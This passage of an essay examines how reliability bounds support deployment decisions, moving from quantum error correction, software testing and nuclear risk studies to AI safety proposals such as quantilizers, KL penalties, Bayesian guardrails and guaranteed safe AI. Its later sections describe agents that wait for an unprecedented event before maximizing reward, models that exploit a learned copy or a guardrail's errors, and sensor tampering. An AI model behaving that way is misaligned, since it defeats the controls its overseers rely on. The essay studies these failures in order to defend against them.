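If ε is half of ε₀, the last factor is 1/4 at the first level, 1/16 at the second, 1/256 at the third and 1/65,536 at the fourth. If ε is twice ε₀, the factor grows just as fast and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees that adding levels improves reliability only when ε is less than ε₀.

Aliferis and colleagues proved that the threshold ε₀ is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or one fault in about 37,000 operations. Many pairs of faults are harmless, so they counted only the harmful pairs, with a computer's help. Their lower bound was the best proved at the time, but Knill's numerical work on a different scheme had already suggested a threshold of about 3%, roughly 1,100 times higher.

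Simulations of the surface code, which many hardware groups use, give values between these two. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7–0.8% and cites predictions of 0.7–1.1%. Below the threshold, the logical error rate should be roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code distance. At p = 0.5% and a threshold of 0.75%, this formula predicts that increasing d from 3 to 17 reduces the logical error rate by a factor of about 17, while the simulation found a factor of about 15.

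An engineer who treated the proved value as a requirement would have demanded components with fault rates about 275 times lower than the surface-code simulations called for. The two figures concern different codes and noise models, so the ratio doesn't measure only how loose the proof is. Still, hardware with a fault rate above a proved lower limit on the threshold won't necessarily fail.

### What the hardware had to show

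Google's quantum team reported in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) that a distance-5 code had a slightly lower error rate per cycle than distance-3 codes, 2.914% against 3.028%. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) described a distance-7 code that clearly operated below the threshold.

In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested a different family of codes, called color codes, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Each run stored one logical qubit through 20 rounds of error correction.

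| Code distance | Physical qubits | Failed runs | Logical error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each increase in distance reduced the error rate about twelvefold. The last row is based on only three failures. If the runs are independent, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate at distance 7 is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per round. This is an a posteriori bound on the assembled system and doesn't require a proved threshold.

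Experimenters also had to check the assumption that faults are independent. A qubit can leak out of the two states that the code uses and disturb its neighbours until something resets it, so a single leak can cause several faults. Lavasani and colleagues added a step that uses light to push leaked qubits back into those states, which reduced logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. They then found that error signals were significantly correlated only within the same round and between neighbouring rounds. From the data, they also found and corrected a flaw in how the machine's software tracked the qubits' phases.

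The loose proofs had established that arbitrarily long quantum computations are possible in principle. They had also shown that the number of physical operations needed for each operation in the original computation grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. Aliferis and colleagues add that any such machine must run operations in parallel, because errors can occur in several places at once, and must replace used qubits with fresh ones, because it can't otherwise remove the disorder that noise creates. Engineers could use these results without a realistic threshold, but they had to measure fault rates and correlations on each machine.

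### When composition is safe

Filan's transistor example works because computers can detect and correct faults without knowing the right answer in advance, and because the faults are mostly independent. Errors in a theory usually aren't like this. If three copies of an agent use the same mistaken decision theory, they will make the same mistake, and a vote among them won't reveal it. Filan also specified uncorrelated failures in the other example, a market that stays predictable although individual traders are sometimes irrational.

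A theory of agents could safely support several levels if each level corrected more error than it added. This requires a check whose mistakes differ from those of the theory, such as DAgger's expert or Kosoy's advisor, and errors small enough for the check to handle. Mistakes must also be reversible, since a correction is useless once the agent has entered a trap. No agent theory with proved bounds meets all three requirements for an agent in the open world.

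Developers can instead measure the finished system. If a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is below 1%, no matter how its errors compound or how many theories went into its design. Shah's argument is then much weaker, because the theory only has to suggest a design worth testing. The argument still fully applies to conditions that developers can't test.

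## What a deployment decision needs from a bound

A hospital deciding whether to buy a robot needs more than a record of 300 trials without a failure. It also has to know what counted as a failure, where the trials took place and whether a failure rate of up to 1% is low enough. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states the general rule that, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, a claim of dependability is useful only if it specifies exactly what it covers.

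### The parts of a certifying claim

A claim that can support a deployment decision has six parts, which this table illustrates for a robot that carries medicines around a hospital.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A collision that injures someone |
| Threshold | One injury per 100,000 trips |
| Operating conditions | Indoor trips at walking speed in hospitals |
| Confidence | 95% |
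| Inputs that someone can measure | The numbers of test trips and injuries |
| Assumptions that someone can check | Test trips are independent and resemble later ones, and the software stays the same |

Several bounds on agents fail on the last two rows. For example, Solomonoff's bound depends on K(μ), which is uncomputable, and Kosoy's requires a perfectly safe advisor.

The right unit for measuring harm depends on how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate per hour for a computer that continuously controls something dangerous, and a failure probability per demand for an emergency shutdown system that seldom acts. For flight controls, a rate per flight may be better than a rate per hour because failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

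The threshold should depend on the consequences of failure and on the alternative. The most often quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems. A surgical robot could have a much higher threshold and still reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too. The airliner requirement formally excluded software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini considered it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

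### How loose a certifying bound can be

A bound can certify a system even if it is far above the true risk, as long as it is below the threshold. Suppose the hospital robot's true risk is one injury in ten million trips, and the threshold is 100 times higher, at one in 100,000. A bound of one in 200,000 would certify the robot, even though it is 50 times the true risk. If the threshold were one in five million, a bound only three times the true risk would be too high to certify it.

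A valid but loose bound may lead a buyer to reject a safe system, though it will seldom lead them to accept a dangerous one. An estimate may be more accurate and still give less protection. If it is too low as often as it is too high, it can easily fall below the buyer's threshold for acceptable risk when the true risk is above that threshold.

Engineers can sometimes compensate for a loose bound by adding a safety margin. A builder who knows a beam's strength only roughly can use a thicker beam. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such margin, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when stress exceeds some identifiable level.

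Even then, a priori bounds are seldom small enough, so the number in a certificate usually comes from a posteriori evidence, such as a test of the finished system.

### What a clean test shows

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the bound for such a test. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives

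p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

With δ at 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, which gives the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. If some trials fail, the bound is the largest failure rate that would produce at most the observed number of failures with probability at least δ.

| Injuries in n test trips | Bound on the injury rate | Trips needed to show one in 100,000 |
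|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.7 million |

The tester has to choose the number of trips in advance. A team that plans 300,000 trips, sees one injury and then extends the test to 474,000 has given itself a second chance to pass, so its confidence is below 95%.

Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight". If the true rate is 3/n, a clean test happens about 5% of the time, so anyone who quoted a smaller limit would be wrong more often than promised. The bound is also much tighter than Hoeffding's when failures are rare. After 10,000 trials without an error, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error rate to 0.012, while the rule of three limits it to 0.0003. Langford warns against the common practice of reporting the average error plus or minus two standard deviations, because after a clean test this interval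 has zero width and puts the error rate at exactly zero.

Independent sampling is the only assumption in Langford's model that nobody can verify. The system must also stay the same after the test. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that developers of self-driving cars lose their statistical evidence as soon as they change the code. It cites an estimate that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers, who cause about one fatality per 100 million miles. Waymo claimed 20 million miles at the time. Even if there had been no fatalities over that distance, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 15 fatalities per 100 million miles.

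### One failure in a billion hours

To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 copies about 340 years of continuous testing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even without a failure, that would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times too high.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered several shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. They required at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, which at ten inputs per second means about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would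 reach this level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But some inputs are harder than others, so the versions can fail on the same ones. If 1% of the inputs on which one version fails also make the other fail, both fail together once in a million demands. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, extra versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

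Accelerated testing works for some systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the average wait for a failure at Butler and Finelli's required rate is about 1.3 years. Flight controls already receive ten or more inputs a second, so their developers gain nothing from testing at that speed.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main limit then becomes doubt about the simulator and about the program that checks whether each output is correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. What a developer can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required.

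Regulators have mostly relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the aviation standard DO-178B as requiring a very low failure probability but accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody can prove a probability that low. Defenders of the standard cited the impossibility of proof as a reason to keep it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

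### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it a probability of 1/2 of surviving another t hours. A stronger conclusion requires evidence from before the test, such as the record of similar products. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their target, and the assessor has no other information, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new product is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

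Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such evidence without claiming more than it supports. The assessor states a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the method finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a formula for the probability that the software will handle its next m demands.

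Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and has no opinion about the other 10%. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the formula gives a probability of at least 0.88 that the program will handle the next 10,000. This lower bound was already 0.81 before any testing, so most of the assurance comes from the initial belief. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability falls on a failure rate of about 8 in 100,000, because a program with that rate could well pass the test and then fail later.

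*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied this approach to self-driving cars. With some prior evidence of safety, 69 million miles without a fatality could be enough, instead of the 275 million that the RAND research organization had calculated. But if fatalities occur, the method can require more driving than RAND's.

When an assessor doubts that tests are independent, more failure-free tests can lower their confidence in a program. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculated that this confidence rises as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean that the tests keep repeating one another rather than that the program is reliable.

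Littlewood and Strigini also suggest claiming that a program has no dangerous faults at all, because good development practice is better evidence for that than for a particular tiny failure rate. If an assessor is 90% sure that the program has none, the probability that it ever fails is at most 10%, however long the aircraft fly. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gave the fleet of 1,000 aircraft the same 10% probability over 30 years. But the consequences could be worse if the program does have a fault, because every aircraft would share it and it could cause many crashes.

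### Verifying a theorem's condition

A theorem can certify a system only if its conditions hold for that system. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, verify one such condition, stability, by computer. Stability means that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's loss on any case. It implies a small average generalization gap, but to prove stability, theorists usually had to assume convenient properties of the training method and the loss.

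Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's software repeats the training run with an interval in place of each weight. At every step, it makes the intervals wide enough to cover the weights that would have resulted if someone had replaced up to k training examples. The final intervals therefore contain every network that those replacements could have produced. Running a new case through them gives a range of losses, and the width of that range limits how much the replacements could change the loss on that case.

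This result applies to one data set. To cover others from the same source, the method also includes data sets that differ in more examples, gives these less weight, and multiplies the largest weighted result by a correction factor. At the default setting and 95% confidence, the factor is about 3.9. The software also verifies that the loss stays within finite limits for any training data. If it can't verify this, the bound is vacuous.

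A buyer would find the certificate incomplete. It bounds the average gap over all the training sets the source might have supplied, and the gap for the network on sale may be larger. An appendix bounds the gap for the particular network, but with 10,000 examples that bound is more than 240 times the certified change in loss. The intervals also tend to widen with depth and training time. In the experiments with large language models, the researchers trained and certified only a small classifier on top of each model. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent, which the software can't check.

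### When the argument may be wrong

A certificate also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an argument supports a bound of 10⁻⁹ but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The second term is then 10⁻⁵, so the overall risk is about 10,000 times the bound. Changing one part of this case at a time gives the following results.

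| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tighten the bound to 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Halve the chance that the argument is unsound | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add a safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.01% if the argument is unsound | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Add an independent and equally reliable second argument | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

A tighter bound therefore barely reduces the risk here, while an independent argument reduces it about 900-fold. If the assessor can't limit the risk in the unsound case, the cautious choice is to set that risk to 1, which makes the overall risk at least one in 1,000.

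A one-in-1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

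Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof protects mainly against errors of calculation. If the chance of a calculation error is 0.1% and the chance that the model doesn't fit the system is 1%, a perfect proof checker reduces the total only from about 1.1% to 1%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly wrote in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false.

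One objection is that doubt about an argument could equally mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could count as small enough. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt until it is acceptable for the stakes. Correcting for this doubt hardly matters for modest claims, since adding 10⁻⁵ to a bound of 1% changes no decision.

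In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) also regard uncertainty about safety claims as inevitable and expect expert judgement to remain important.

### A few likely assumptions

In the debate over MIRI's work, Demski proposed seeking high confidence through an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. This does not require an accurate theory of the whole system. Security engineers want the same kind of argument. They don't usually need exact models of attackers, and a system that relies on such models is less likely to be secure. If an argument has three assumptions, each 99.9% likely, the chance that any is false is at most 0.3%, even if they are not independent. With 100 such assumptions, it could be as high as 10%.

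Shah replied that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build. He argued that if the theory of rationality is imprecise, assumptions about that system are hard even to state and nearly impossible to be very confident in, because they are at least one level above the theory. Demski agreed that the crux was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support several levels.

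Demski's approach and Shah's condition are compatible, and the rule of three satisfies both. It needs only a few assumptions, all about the finished system and its tests, and no theory of how the system works. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker partly meet Shah's condition, because they check stability on the actual training run. The theorems about Solomonoff prediction and delegative learning don't include such a check. Until someone shows that their assumptions hold for a real agent, the number of assumptions they make matters little.

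### Reactor risk as a ranking and as a total

Nuclear regulators have used one set of figures both to rank hazards and to judge overall safety. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reactor safety originally relied on a qualitative approach of conservative design and several layers of defence. In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which added calculated probabilities.

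The study used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to its components. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling then fails 1% of the time, and the containment building then fails 10% of the time. This sequence would release radioactive material once in a million reactor-years. A common cause, such as a fire that disables several systems at once, can make the sequence much more likely than the product of the separate failure rates.

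When it released the study, the commission announced that people living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of fatal injury in a reactor accident. After a congressman raised concerns, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated the uncertainty, and they attributed this to inadequate data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause.

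The group nevertheless thought the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. It complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect the study's finding that small coolant leaks, disturbances of normal operation and human error were important contributors to the risk. The group advised against using the method to determine absolute risks unless analysts had enough data and could quantify the uncertainties.

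The commission accepted these findings in January 1979. It no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method and the study's component parts. Lewis (1979), a commission staff lawyer and not the physicist, circulated the policy statement with a survey of how the staff had used the study. The survey found three uses that needed reconsideration, one of which had taken the total probability of a core melt as the benchmark for a safety target. Two months after the policy statement, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island caused a small loss-of-coolant accident, which operators' mistakes turned into a partial core melt. The study had ranked both small loss-of-coolant accidents and human error as important.

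A ranking of hazards can be correct even when the estimate of total risk is badly wrong, just as loose bounds can still rank models correctly, but only if the errors affect all the hazards alike. The review group was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, so it also doubted part of the ranking.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the total as cautious. It argued that the average was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low, but agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13. If that was right, regulators could have used four times the average as an upper bound, with a suitable threshold. The review group had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them, so it could not endorse such a bound. One member, Frank von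 Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by operating experience.

Regulators use calculated risks to help decide which equipment and procedures need the most attention, an approach they now call risk-informed regulation. They still require conservative design and several layers of defence, so a plant's licence does not depend only on the calculated total risk.

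## AI safety proposals that rest on a bound

Some AI safety researchers want deployment decisions to depend more on a proved bound than nuclear licensing depends on calculated risk, because nobody can safely run thousands of trials of an agent that might cause a catastrophe. They base their bounds on other evidence, such as the record of a trusted person or a set of theories about how the world works.

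### Quantilizers

An agent that maximizes a flawed objective may find an extreme plan that scores well and does great harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and causes a crash. The page summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, for an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the trades a human might make and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

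An action that has probability p under the trusted distribution has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

The proof works without a description of the possible harms, so designers don't have to list them all. The factor 1/q can't be reduced in general, because all the harmful actions might lie in the top fraction q. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

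Suppose a human trader's actions cause a crash once in a million trades. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades. But nobody knows the trader's true rate. If the only evidence is 100,000 trades without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the trader's rate with 95% confidence, and the limit for the quantilizer is 100 times higher, 3 × 10⁻³. Supporting the figure of one in 10,000 would take 3 million trades without a crash.

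Testing the quantilizer itself on 100,000 trades would give a limit 100 times lower, but would expose the market to an unproven agent. Taylor's theorem lets a developer apply the existing human record to an agent that has never run, though this multiplies the limit by 1/q.

The bound can also guide the choice of q. *When to use quantilization* treats the choice as a trade-off between the reward that designers can specify and the hidden cost that they can't. Suppose that the specified rewards of human actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the hidden cost averages 0.1 on the same scale.

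| Top fraction q | Average specified reward | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

The best guarantee here comes from a mild quantilizer. All these figures assume that hidden effects can only be harmful. If ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may lose those benefits and keep the harms, and only pure imitation still has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers the case with hidden benefits the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, and leaves open whether any important narrower task meets Taylor's assumptions.

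A more immediate difficulty is that the bound can become vacuous when decisions are repeated. Suppose harm requires a particular combination of three trades, which a human would make once in a million sequences. An agent that quantilizes each trade separately with q = 0.01 can make each one 100 times likelier, so the limit on the probability of harm is 10⁻⁶ × 100³ = 1, which excludes nothing. A designer who knows that the harms of separate trades simply add up can use a factor of 100 instead of 100³.

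The agent could instead rank whole sequences of trades and pick from the top 1%. This restores the factor of 100 but gives up most of the gain. Over 1,000 trades with independent, normally distributed payoffs, the agent would beat the human by only 0.08 standard deviations per trade, compared with 2.67 if it quantilized each trade.

### When the trusted distribution is a learned copy

A developer would have to approximate the trusted distribution by training a model to copy examples of human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an agent stays close to such a copy instead of to the person. If the copy gives a disastrous trade a probability of one in 10,000 because its training examples don't rule the trade out, a 0.01-quantilizer may make that trade 1% of the time. The human might never make the trade, so checking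 the human's record would not reveal the copy's mistake.

Their theorem concerns a related safeguard, the KL penalty, which developers have used in training language models. It penalizes an agent for behavior to which the copy assigns low probability, using the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the copy's. In the theorem, the copy is an ideal imitator that weighs every program that could describe the human, as in Solomonoff's method. For each such program, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the highest possible reward, so both fit the human data equally well.

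If the switch takes 100 bits to describe, the imitator gives these alternative programs at least 2^−100 of the total weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward incurs a total penalty of only about 100 bits over its lifetime. More human data hardly helps, because the penalty grows only with the complexity of the simplest unprecedented events, which grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

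This argument applies much less to a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses one plan for its whole lifetime, because its ratio can't exceed 100, or about 7 bits. The result does show that a limit relative to a copy of a person isn't automatically a limit relative to the person. When Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with a KL penalty, the model exploited the copy's tendency not to rule out simple behaviors. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which has useful formal bounds but which nobody can compute exactly.

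*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that runs on present systems. Like a quantilizer, it caps how much more likely an action can become than under a safe reference policy. The user sets a tolerable risk, and the software chooses the cap. It reweights data from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each cap, starting from the most cautious, and stops before the estimate, plus a correction for limited data, exceeds the tolerance. The paper's theorem bounds the expected loss for a finite sample and doesn't require a correct model of the rewards or the constraints. In a test on designing biological molecules, moderate caps improved performance because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible ones.

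The method needs a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable and an environment that doesn't change. The number of observations also limits how low a tolerance it can support. In the simplest calibration of this type, with n equally weighted observations and losses between 0 and 1, the correction is about 1/n, so a thousand observations can't support a tolerance below about one in 1,000. That may be low enough for false statements in medical answers, one of the applications that Prinster and colleagues tested, but it is too high for catastrophes.

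### A guardrail based on cautious theories

A developer might have no safe policy to start from, or might want to check each action separately. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail uses many theories of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives.

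Bengio and colleagues take the most alarming prediction among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories by current probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Averaging all the theories' predictions would be unsafe, because the correct theory may be in the minority. Taking the most alarming prediction from any theory, plausible or not, would be safe but would block nearly everything.

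| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average prediction for this action is 0.035. With α = 0.5, the guardrail keeps only theory A and estimates the risk at 0.001. With α = 0.05, it also keeps B, and the estimate rises to 0.2. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories, and the estimate rises to 0.9.

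By the theorem, if the true theory had probability P before any evidence and α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. This holds because the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δP is at most δ. As long as the true theory is kept, the guardrail's estimate is at least the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

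The bound doesn't require independent observations, so it covers an agent whose actions change what it sees. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simpler rule eventually works. The rule uses the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. They don't state how long it takes to start working, so a developer can't know when to start trusting it.

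Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero. An embedded agent can't generally meet this requirement, and a theory that is close to the truth could predict ordinary events well while missing a rare disaster. Even if the true theory is on the list, someone has to know a lower limit on P. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. With 2^1000 theories, α must be so small that the guardrail drops a theory only after overwhelming evidence against it.

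Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, using 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards. If a reward was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even with a higher tolerated probability of harm, and explosions and rewards were both rare. When α was close to 1, it seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like a guardrail that uses the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, which is at the end of the range where the agent could hardly act.

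The guardrail's estimate was above the true theory's prediction far more often than the theorem required. But at large α, these overestimates came mostly from fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore have a good average record and still underestimate the probability of harm from dangerous actions.

A harm threshold for single actions can also allow a high total risk. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one. In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to prevent explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action.

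The theory offers some unexpected guidance about sensor tampering. While the sensors work, data can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "the sensors recorded harm", so an agent might learn to avoid only recorded harm. With a small α, the guardrail keeps both interpretations. If tampering is harmful under either interpretation, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues present the work as a template rather than a working safeguard. They leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution, find the cautious theory quickly enough, and correct for errors in a neural network that estimates the probabilities. An agent might learn to exploit such errors.

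### What a guaranteed safe AI would guarantee

The guardrail could serve as one part of the larger framework that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they consider testing insufficient for this. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

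Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the hospital robot, a complete guarantee might be that the chance of an injury in the next hour is at most one in a million for any behavior of people and equipment that the model allows.

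Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence as a quantitative guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A proved upper limit on the probability of failure is weaker. They also accept an estimate of such a limit that converges to a correct value as computing power grows. Such an estimate may still be too low when the developer stops the computation, so it can't certify a system by itself.

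A safety guarantee with a perfect proof can also fail if the world model is wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 steps, this is 0.905, which leaves up to a 9.5% chance of failure. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an ε of about 10⁻¹¹. The proof assumes the model is correct, so ε must be established by other means.

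### The dispute over world models

Critics of the framework focus on this gap. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson also doubts that, even with such rules, software could get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but none that the craft would land. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that developers study the specific threats directly.

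*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group behind the framework, concedes that the guarantees concern a model but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, if a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof based on it is valid whenever the temperature does stay below 50. Such a model can also specify a set of possible human behaviors without assigning them probabilities, as in Appel and Kosoy's imprecise hypotheses.

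This answers the demand for complete rules and exact starting data, but a vaguer model restricts what the robot can do. Suppose the hospital robot needs half a second to stop, and its model allows people to move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. To be sure of stopping before anyone reaches it, the robot must stay at least 1.5 metres from everyone, so it can't pass anyone in a corridor 2 metres wide. If the model puts no limit on people's speed, it is still correct, but the guarantee can certify only a robot that never moves.

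The reply also proposes monitors that compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. Developers would verify only that the backup could still recover after the main system had run for a short period. Shorter periods don't make the model more accurate, so the chance of an error still accumulates over many periods, but they help if the monitor detects the error before the damage is irreversible. The reply's example of a successful abstraction is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation whose error had no certified bound.

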